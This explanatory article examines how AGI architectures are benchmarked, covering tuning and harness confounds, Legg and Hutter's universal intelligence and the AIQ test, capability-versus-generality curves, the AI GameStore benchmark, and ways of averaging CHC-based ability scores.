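# Benchmarking architectures for artificial general intelligence: generality, robustness and reproducibility

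## What it means to compare architectures rather than trained systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the goal of building a machine that can learn and act across many domains, as people do, instead of excelling at one. An AGI architecture is a design for such a machine that specifies its components, how they connect and how they learn. Researchers have proposed many of these designs and want to know which are better. In AI, they usually make such comparisons with a benchmark, which is a standard set of scored tasks. Researchers can only run a benchmark on a finished system, which combines the design with training data, computing power, the settings its builders chose and the software around it, so the score reflects all of these at once.

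Most candidate architectures fall into four groups. Cognitive architectures, such as the long-standing Soar and ACT-R, consist of hand-designed modules for functions like memory, inference and choosing actions. Reasoning systems are built around a single logic. One example, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), is designed to keep adapting when knowledge and computing resources fall short. The third group consists of single neural networks trained on many tasks, often with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for text, images and actions. Finally, many developers now place a language model inside a harness, software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and passes on its actions.

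*Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017) defines a cognitive architecture as a theory of what stays constant in cognition over time and across domains. It compares this to the architecture of a building, which includes the floors, rooms and doors but not the furniture or the people. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) uses the analogy of a car assembly line. The line fixes the order of the steps, such as fitting the axle before the wheels, but either a worker or a robot may tighten the bolts. Similarly, two teams can train the same network design on different text and get systems of very different ability.

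Language-model agents make the distinction between an architecture and a trained system slightly less clear. If a developer offers the harness itself as the new design, the experimenter has to test the harness and hold the language model fixed, which is the reverse of most comparisons.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark needs tasks, a scoring rule, a reference performance to compare scores with (usually that of people or a specialist program), and test conditions such as time limits and permitted tools. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the task is to answer a word problem, the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence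 of that reasoning, which nobody observes directly.

Reliability is a separate matter. A benchmark is reliable if repeated measurement gives the same result, but as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, it can return the same score every time and still miss much of what it should cover. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics examination that bars calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Even a perfectly stable score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Of the 445 articles they reviewed that present language-model benchmarks, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these estimates or tests, a reader often cannot judge whether a two-point gap would survive a second run.

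*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers want a trustworthy benchmark only as a means to a trustworthy estimate of a capability. Someone comparing architectures also wants to know which part of the system is responsible for that capability, which even a stable and valid measure of it may not show.

### Where a difference in scores comes from

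Suppose one laboratory builds a system on architecture P that scores 70 out of 100, and another builds a system on architecture Q that scores 62. Both used the same data, computing power and harness, but the first laboratory made 50 trial runs to find good settings and the second made 5. The systems therefore differ in both architecture and tuning effort, and several quite different explanations fit the eight-point gap. The table gives invented values for the two scores that nobody measured, P with 5 trial runs and Q with 50.

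| System | Measured score | If tuning explains the gap | If architecture explains most of it | If the two interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, 50 trial runs | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Q, 5 trial runs | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| P, 5 trial runs | none | 61 | 69 | 58 |
| Q, 50 trial runs | none | 71 | 63 | 64 |

If tuning explains the gap, Q is the better design by one point at either level of effort. If architecture explains most of it, P leads by seven points. If the two interact, the better design depends on the amount of tuning, since Q leads by four points after light tuning and P leads by six after heavy tuning. Testing Q with 50 trial runs would give a fair comparison at that level of effort, but finding out whether the ranking depends on the level would require both missing scores.

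Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *ArchSpace*, a public platform for comparing language-model designs. They trained two reference models of about a billion parameters each on the same data, one using the Qwen3.5 design and the other using OLMo3. At the end of training, the Qwen3.5 model averaged 46.3 on a suite of general tasks and the OLMo3 model averaged 40.5. They do not treat this gap as a result about architecture, because they had searched for good settings only for Qwen3.5 and reused them for OLMo3. The OLMo3 model also received about 16% less computation and used different software to generate its answers. They therefore compare each model only with itself at an earlier stage of training. The search for settings used more than ten times as much computation as one training run with known settings, which is presumably why researchers so often don't tune each architecture equally.

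Wang and colleagues ask that new proposals use the same training data, validation data and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units). Contributors then compare the new design with the old at five computing budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, because an advantage at one budget may not hold at another. They must also record failed trials and say how they chose their settings.

Matching can fail in ways that are hard to notice. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and holds the rest fixed. The researchers removed some position-related terms from a network's attention mechanism and gave both versions the same random seed, which should have given their shared parameters the same starting values. But 53 of the 140 shared parameter blocks started out different, because the two programs drew their random numbers in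 a different order. The experiment tested whether the removal changed the benefit of one way of preparing training data over another. The estimated change was −0.69 before the researchers copied the starting values across and +0.07 afterward, with an interval that included zero. The network without the terms still performed worse overall after this correction.

With agents, changing the harness can reverse a ranking. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. On 63 command-line tasks from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the OpenHands harness. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each comparison held the harness fixed, but the winner changed, as in the last column of the table. This seems to be partly because PI sets no default time limit on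 commands, so a command that hangs returns no signal. GPT set its own limits on most of its commands.

Scores also depend on how well the harness fits the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a complete adapter replaced the bare-bones one connecting it to the test. One model has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, because of differences in the software around it. The model matters too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on software repair, a newer Claude model raised the score of a single harness from 49.0% to 73.2%, while a change of harness raised GPT-4o's score from 23.2% to 38.8%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticizes the typical practice of publishing a score with the model's name but without describing the rest of the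 system.

This difficulty predates large neural networks. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues distinguish the fixed architecture from the knowledge that programmers put into it and the knowledge it acquires through experience. They worried that good behaviour might owe more to how cleverly the knowledge was programmed than to the architecture. AMBR, a programme sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had compared four architectures on a few tasks in a single domain. One lesson Laird and colleagues took from it was that such prior knowledge is hard to control for.

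### Six properties that come apart

The choice of experiment also depends on what the designers claim, and AGI researchers make several kinds of claim that are easy to confuse.

Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform competently, as distinct from how high its best scores are. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill elsewhere without substantial reprogramming, as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) notes. Laird and colleagues expect a general system to manage a great variety of problems but rarely to be optimal at any of them.

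Robustness is how well performance holds when the task, its wording or the surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Breadth does not guarantee it. A system could handle a hundred tasks but fail most of them once someone rephrased the instructions, while the controller of a single machine might tolerate almost any disturbance but be unable to do anything else.

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance at another. It is called forward transfer when the other task is learned later and backward transfer when it was learned earlier. Backward transfer is negative when new learning damages an old skill. A system can be general without any transfer, for example if its builders trained a separate module for each task.

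Self-improvement is a gain in performance, or in the ability to make further gains, that the system itself produces. A high score is poor evidence of it, and the notation in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) helps show why. Let S(t) be a system's problem-solving ability at time t, and S′(t) the rate at which that ability changes. For an ordinary program, S is constant and S′ is zero. In standard machine learning, S rises during training and then levels off, so S′ falls towards zero. Wang, who designed NARS, intends it to keep learning, with S′ roughly constant. A test on one day measures S on that day, and nobody can calculate S′ from it without knowing where the system started. If a system were also improving its ability to learn, S′ would rise, and detecting that would take a series of measurements.

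Reproducibility and replication concern the evidence about a system. A result is reproducible if the same materials and procedure give it again. Replication means rebuilding the system or experiment independently to see whether the finding holds. Rerunning the original code for the ablation with mismatched starting values would presumably have given the same misleading estimate, and only a fresh implementation or a close look at the starting values would have exposed the error. A finding may also survive an independent rebuild even though the original code no longer runs. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call from the US standards agency NIST for comments on a draft guide, due by March 2026, describes consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as only beginning to emerge.

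### The search for a shared benchmark

AGI researchers saw the need for common measurements early. In their summary of an October 2008 workshop in Michigan, Laird and colleagues reported few comparisons between systems and no shared testbeds. Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* lists seven requirements. Success on the benchmark should reflect the field's real goals (fitness) and demand a wide range of problem solving (breadth), and the result should be a quantity (specificity). The test should be cheap to run (low cost), easy to explain to someone with a high-school education (simplicity), and usable on both primitive and advanced systems (range). It should also reward performance on a task, whatever the method (task focus). Task focus keeps a benchmark neutral between rival schools, but the score then covers the whole system, including its programmed knowledge.

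In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) later made a similar argument for graded benchmarks over pass-or-fail tests such as making a coffee. Two systems that both fail such a test are hard to compare, and small improvements do not show in the result.

Researchers did not go on to agree on a single benchmark. Rohrer pointed to the variety of backgrounds in the field and the lack of an accepted definition of intelligence. He also admitted a conflict of interest, since researchers may favour tests on which their own systems would do well. He advised adopting several useful benchmarks rather than waiting for one that everybody accepted.

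Adams and colleagues, whose article grew out of an October 2009 workshop in Knoxville, considered the lack of a common framework for collaboration and comparison the greatest impediment to progress. They settled on seven scenarios. In one, a system would learn video games its developers had never seen. Another involved a preschool for robots or virtual agents, and a third the school reading curriculum. They refused to rank the underlying abilities in order of development because any fixed order would have favoured one camp. Robotics groups tended to start with perception and movement, and logic groups with language and inference. They added that nearly every project that gave its system a body had done so in its own incompatible and typically unrepeatable way.

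Wang's more basic objection is that no common benchmark can rank AGI projects by intelligence, because they have different aims. Some try to imitate the brain, some try to match human behaviour, and NARS aims at adaptation under scarce knowledge and resources. He accepts comparisons of skill at a particular application, though, so a researcher can still ask which of two systems forgets less, or recovers better from a disturbance, without first settling what intelligence is.

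Wang (2010), in *The Evaluation of AGI Systems*, proposed that evaluation should combine comparison with human intelligence and theoretical analysis of each model's assumptions. The theory is still underdeveloped. In 2026, De los Riscos and colleagues found that no formal framework existed for comparing AGI architectures and began building one from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them.

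## Averaging over all environments: universal intelligence and the AIQ test

One way around the disagreement between schools is to measure only what a system achieves, regardless of how it works. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and expressed this as a formula that applies equally to a cognitive architecture, a neural network or a person.

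An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a number called the reward. Almost any task fits this scheme. A game of chess, for example, could pay 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. The other factor, 2^(−K(μ)), is a weight that depends only on how simple the environment is.

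K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The reference machine determines the language the program is written in. It is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, including a simulation of any other computer.

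Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total would not be finite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Because simple environments count for more, agents that look for simple patterns first will tend to score higher.

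The formula gives some sensible rankings. Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess and chess carries a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after each observation would score higher, because the table helps at least a little in many environments. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score, since human brains are specialised for processing input from human senses, and thought that some learning algorithms might outscore them.

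### How the choice of machine changes the score

Suppose there are only two environments, a coin-guessing game and a maze. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the coin game and 0.1 in the maze, and agent B's is the reverse. On reference machine U, the shortest program for the coin game is 1 bit long and the shortest for the maze is 3 bits, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.125. (Real programs would be much longer.) Agent A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625 and agent B scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.1625. On another machine, W, the maze takes 1 bit and the coin game 3, so the two agents' scores swap.

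| Agent | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Score on machine U | Score on machine W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1625 | 0.4625 |

The ranking reverses although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter point out that K is nearly independent of the machine, because switching machines adds at most the length of a fixed program that translates one machine's programs for the other. But K appears in an exponent, so small changes in K can change the weights greatly. In the example, each K changes by only two bits, which multiplies or divides a weight by four. A 20-bit translator would allow a factor of about a million.

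Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious this is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but by construction it has the highest possible universal intelligence if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

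If the machines differ, AIXI can score near the bottom. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left, and the environment gives no reward forever after a first step to the left but the maximum reward forever after any other first step. On some reference machines, this environment's program is so short that it takes 99% of the total weight. AIXI scores at most 0.01 on such a machine, while any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99.

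A similar construction gives weak agents high scores. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. If the universal machine gives that environment enough weight, doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes. An AIXI built on such a machine would also follow the rule for as long as it expected rewards above some small threshold, because it would never risk breaking the rule and so would never learn that doing so was harmless. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

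These are existence proofs, and nobody would choose such a machine by accident. Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that it and an ordinary machine can translate each other's programs with few extra bits, but with the threshold at 0.001, the rigged machine needs at most ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The requirement also assumes that somebody has already picked the ordinary machine. An earlier attempt sought a stable probability distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

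*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence on the choice of machine could be a feature, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up the claim to a single universal ranking. Anyone comparing architectures would have to defend their choice of machine much as they would defend a choice of benchmark.

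The same work proposes restricting the choice of machine so that swapping how an agent treats rewards and punishments exactly negates its score. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) develops this symmetry as a candidate for an inherently desirable property, though it describes such properties as elusive. The restriction rules out some machines, but one could presumably build a symmetric machine that still favoured chess.

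Two papers on prediction address a milder form of the same problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) partly answers what a natural machine is: any class of machines with good properties for prediction must exclude arbitrary weightings. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the choice of machine as a convention. Agreeing on a machine would let laboratories compare scores, but it would not show that the environments with short programs are the ones that matter.

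Other critics object to the weighting regardless of which reference machine is used. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score. An architecture that did better only in complex environments would therefore score almost no higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes testing decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler ones more weight.

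### The AIQ test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a random sample and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

The AIQ test avoids calculating K. A computer generates random bits until they form a complete program, which becomes an environment. Any particular program of length n appears with probability 2^(−n), so shorter programs appear more often and no separate weighting is needed. The agent interacts with each sampled environment for a fixed number of steps, and its AIQ is its average reward. However, the testers know only the length of the program they drew, which may not be the shortest one for that environment.

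The AIQ test uses BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as its reference machine and adds an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and an observation. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so the test discards any that exceed 1,000 computing steps in a cycle. One bit of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is reversed, which gives an agent acting at random an expected score of zero.

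Legg and Veness deliberately chose a simple language. A language built around lists would favour environments with list-like structure, and one built around logical rules would favour logical puzzles. They thought a complex machine should ideally resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often as it does in life, but such a machine would be far harder to build.

They tested six agents. Random acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes. Q(0) and Q(λ) are forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. HLQ(λ) is similar but also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures before it acts. With 100,000 steps per environment, the scores rose in that order, from Random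 to MC-AIXI.

Legg and Veness had expected this order, and they treat the agreement as a sign that the test gives sensible results. The evidence is modest, since it rests on six agents and their designers' intuitions. But AIQ suits the comparison of architectures better than most benchmarks in one respect, because the agents learn within each trial and differences in training data hardly matter. Legg and Veness also searched for good settings for each learning agent rather than tuning only one.

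A single architecture has many AIQs, depending on its computing budget and the time allowed for learning. In shorter trials, every learning agent scored lower and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. MC-AIXI's AIQ rose consistently when it considered more simulated futures. Letting it learn from a longer stretch of history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

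To test whether the choice of reference machine mattered, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on BF's tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the computation limit. The results stayed qualitatively the same. However, these are all small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness acknowledged that BF gave them a single data point about reference machines.

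Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, tried to replicate the results. The scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents corresponded well with the originals, but those of MC-AIXI differed. MC-AIXI was the most elaborate of these agents, and AGI researchers most want to compare elaborate agents. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but found that it was sensitive to its settings, required a demanding search for good agent settings, and might not yet be complex enough to separate agents clearly.

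Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, applied AIQ to two deep reinforcement-learning methods, VPG and PPO, which train a neural network to choose actions. Given enough training time, both reached a maximum similar to that of Q-learning. With little training time the differences were large, and PPO learned faster than VPG. The length of the test therefore affects whether one method appears clearly better than the others, and the right length depends on whether one cares about eventual skill or how efficiently an agent acquires it.

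### Separating capability from generality

An average also doesn't show how an agent's successes are distributed across environments. Of two agents with the same AIQ, one might be moderately good in all of them, while the other is excellent in half and useless in the rest. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed distinguishing such agents by plotting success against difficulty.

An environment with high Kolmogorov complexity can still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The 2021 method therefore needs a separate difficulty scale, such as the number of items to remember or the computation needed to find a solution. For each level of difficulty, the tester records the share of tasks the agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the resulting curve.

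Generality depends on the shape of the curve. Let H be the average difficulty of the tasks that the agent solves, counting each difficulty level equally. If an agent solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, H is exactly half of Ψ. The spread measures the departure from that ideal:

S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

Generality is 1/S, so it is infinite for the ideal agent and falls as successes scatter towards harder tasks while easier ones go unsolved.

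Here are two invented agents, one steady and one patchy, on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

| Difficulty | Steady agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | ██████████ 100% | █████ 50% |
| 2–4 | ██████████ 100% | █████ 50% |
| 4–6 | █████ 50% | █████ 50% |
| 6–8 | 0% | █████ 50% |
| 8–10 | 0% | █████ 50% |
| Capability (Ψ) | 5 | 5 |
| Average difficulty solved (H) | 2.6 | 5 |
| Spread (S) | 1 | 5 |
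| Generality (1/S) | 1 | 0.2 |

Both have a capability of 5, but the steady agent is five times as general. The patchy agent might solve every number puzzle but fail even the easiest word puzzles. The method detects this without anyone sorting the puzzles by type, as long as the test includes easy puzzles of the type the agent fails. A highly general agent is not necessarily very capable, since one that solved all the trivial tasks and nothing else would also have a perfect generality score.

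In real test results, high capability does not always come with high generality. In a test where 48 people and 12 programs had to continue series of letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but missed simple series of other kinds. Among 496 people solving mazes, capability and generality had almost no correlation (0.03). In an object-recognition task the correlation was 0.92, although the limited range of difficulties may have produced much of it.

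The method avoids weighting every possible task, but its results depend on the choice of difficulty scale, which brings back part of the problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied two difficulty scales to the same answers from 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. When difficulty meant how many similar flowers belonged to a different species, a neural network had the highest capability and a type of decision tree the highest generality. When it meant the depth at which a decision tree separated a flower from the others, a linear discriminant had the highest capability and a support vector machine the highest generality.

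### AI GameStore: sampling the games people play

Legg and Veness had imagined a reference machine that resembled the real world. *AI GameStore* (2026), by Ying, Truong and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, gets closer to this by sampling from things that people have made. It proposes testing machines on all the games that people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. The paper contrasts this with universal distributions over programs, which would put most of the weight on games that nobody would want to build or play. Its approach makes the test openly human-centred, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on imitating humans.

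Nobody can sample from every conceivable game, so the researchers started with popular ones. They took the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from Steam. After filtering by popularity, ratings and suitability, they kept 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each as a small browser game, an automated process tested it for bugs, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to produce, so the benchmark can keep growing as its older games become familiar. The researchers published ten games and kept 90 private to limit contamination.

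The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven models that accept both text and images played all 100 games three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so a harness paused the game every second while the model chose its next actions. The harness also gave the model recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. The models also took more than ten times as long as the people.

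This figure is a geometric mean, which is highly sensitive to very low scores. Ying and colleagues calculated it after setting the human median in each game to 100 and raising any score below 1 to 1. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and typically reached 10–30% of the human level on most of the others. Suppose a model scored 1 on 35 games and 30 on the other 65. Its geometric mean would be about 9 and its ordinary mean about 20. If the floor were 0.1 instead of 1, and the 35 failures were at that floor, the same play would give a geometric mean of about 4.

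The researchers also rated how heavily each game relied on seven abilities, and the models did worst on games that demanded a lot of memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap. Although the models could act only on what they had seen at the last pause, they did about as badly on games that needed little quick coordination, such as puzzles, as they did overall.

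The harness may have mattered more than this suggests. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) connected a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a harness that stores every image from the game and lets the model look back at any of them in full detail. With this harness, the model exceeded the human median on the ten public games and scored far higher than it did with a minimal harness. Some of the original seven models' trouble with memory may therefore have come from limits on what their harness stored, although they never played with the new one. Han and colleagues cannot rule out that the public games were in the model's training data, so a run on the 90 private games would be a better test.

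The sample has its own bias, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge. To qualify, a game needed at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. It also had to be playable within a few minutes, have a numerical score, work with a keyboard alone and require little specialised knowledge, which excluded poker. Action and casual games are the most common types. The sample largely lacks games that involve long stories, months of practice or negotiation with other players, as well as games that a language model could not rebuild in a short program. The researchers plan to add longer and more social games, but each addition will change the mixture, so a system's average could rise or fall even if the system stayed the same.

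## Scoring systems against a map of human abilities

Ying and colleagues chose their games first and then rated the abilities each one needed. Psychologists who write intelligence tests usually start with a list of abilities and devise tasks for each. Two groups have proposed testing AI systems the psychologists' way.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who are good at remembering digits are usually good at remembering words, the method attributes both skills to one underlying ability. CHC theory has three layers, with more than 80 narrow abilities at the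 bottom, broad ones such as visual processing above them, and a single general factor, g, at the top.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and level of these abilities. They score systems in ten domains worth ten percentage points each, so 100% means AGI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started from a list of 16 broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones.

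Their proposal describes tasks and gives examples instead of fixing a set of questions, and anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. To test long-term memory storage, an examiner might mention an address and ask for it later in the day. To test adaptation, which is part of on-the-spot reasoning, the system sorts cards by an unstated rule that it must work out from being told whether each choice was right.

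| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

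The paper's abstract gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, but the scores for its separate abilities add up to 57%. The extra point comes from a summary table that lists working memory as 5.

The ten domains have equal weights, but the abilities within them don't. Speech recognition is worth four points, while planning and musical judgement, such as picking out a wrong note, are worth one each.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested something similar about the company's new GPT-6 Astra. Neither cited a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with many earlier proposals and noted that nobody had tested the model directly on some of the dimensions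 in those proposals.

Results from other benchmarks are hard to convert into a score on this scheme. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so this result would add no points over GPT-5. A newer model could gain much more in domains where GPT-5 scored badly, such as memory storage.

### Averaging an uneven profile

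Suppose one system scores 50% in all ten domains, and another scores 100% in five and 0% in the rest. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 50% for the first system and 0% for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. Human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, so Fourati thinks a general system needs adequate ability in every domain. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages:

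AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati averages the result over every p from −1 to 1, which gives scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

Fourati points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58% (the Pro version scored about 18%). This is weak support for the 24% figure, because the share of puzzles solved and the level of human proficiency are measured on different scales.

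The geometric mean also has problems. The table below shows both means for the two invented systems, GPT-5's 57% profile, and two altered versions of that profile.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean with zeros raised to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Five at 100%, five at 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 39% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% | 60% | 54% | 54% |
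| GPT-5 with storage and retrieval merged | 61% | 54% | 54% |

The choice of floor matters here, as it did in AI GameStore, because GPT-5's one zero strongly affects its geometric mean. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16% from the earlier 58% profile. A 1% floor would give 39%.

The last row is more worrying because it shows how much the geometric mean depends on where the boundaries between abilities are drawn. CHC theory treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. If they had kept it whole and given GPT-5 the average of its two scores, 20%, its overall geometric mean would have been 54% instead of 0%. Finer divisions lower the scores. When Fourati takes geometric means within the domains as well, GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% and its auditory processing from 60%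 to about 1%. Redrawing the boundaries also changes the arithmetic mean, but much less.

A geometric mean of zero can also be too harsh, since a person with severe amnesia who could still talk, reason and do arithmetic would score the same as someone in a coma. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arithmetic mean can be too generous, because a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. The profile is more useful for comparing architectures, because two designs with the same total may fail at different things.

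### Weights and repeated tests

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weights treat very different failures as equivalent. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds would therefore give more weight to abilities on which others depend. The best way to find these would be to impair one ability in an AI system and measure how much the others decline. Until researchers can do that, Reynolds would base the weights on both how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence (g) in people and a judgement about which abilities depend on which.

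Reynolds offers an illustrative set of weights:

- 14% for reasoning
- 13% each for general knowledge and mathematics
- 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing
- 8% each for visual and auditory processing
- 7% each for memory storage and retrieval
- 6% for speed

These weights undercut the argument for them, because storage counts for less than it did under equal weighting. As a result, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 64%. A system with no long-term storage could score up to 93%, compared with 90% under equal weights.

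The reliance on human data is probably the cause. Almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form lasting memories, so differences in memory storage may explain little of the variation between people, even though losing that ability would be disastrous. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional and advises laboratories to also report the equal-weight score and how much the result changes under other reasonable weights.

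Other choices would change the totals more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws its domains from CHC theory, but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning. A language model with no body could score at most 50% on that scheme, however well it reasoned. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory fixes the list of domains, but the proposers choose the weights, the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores.

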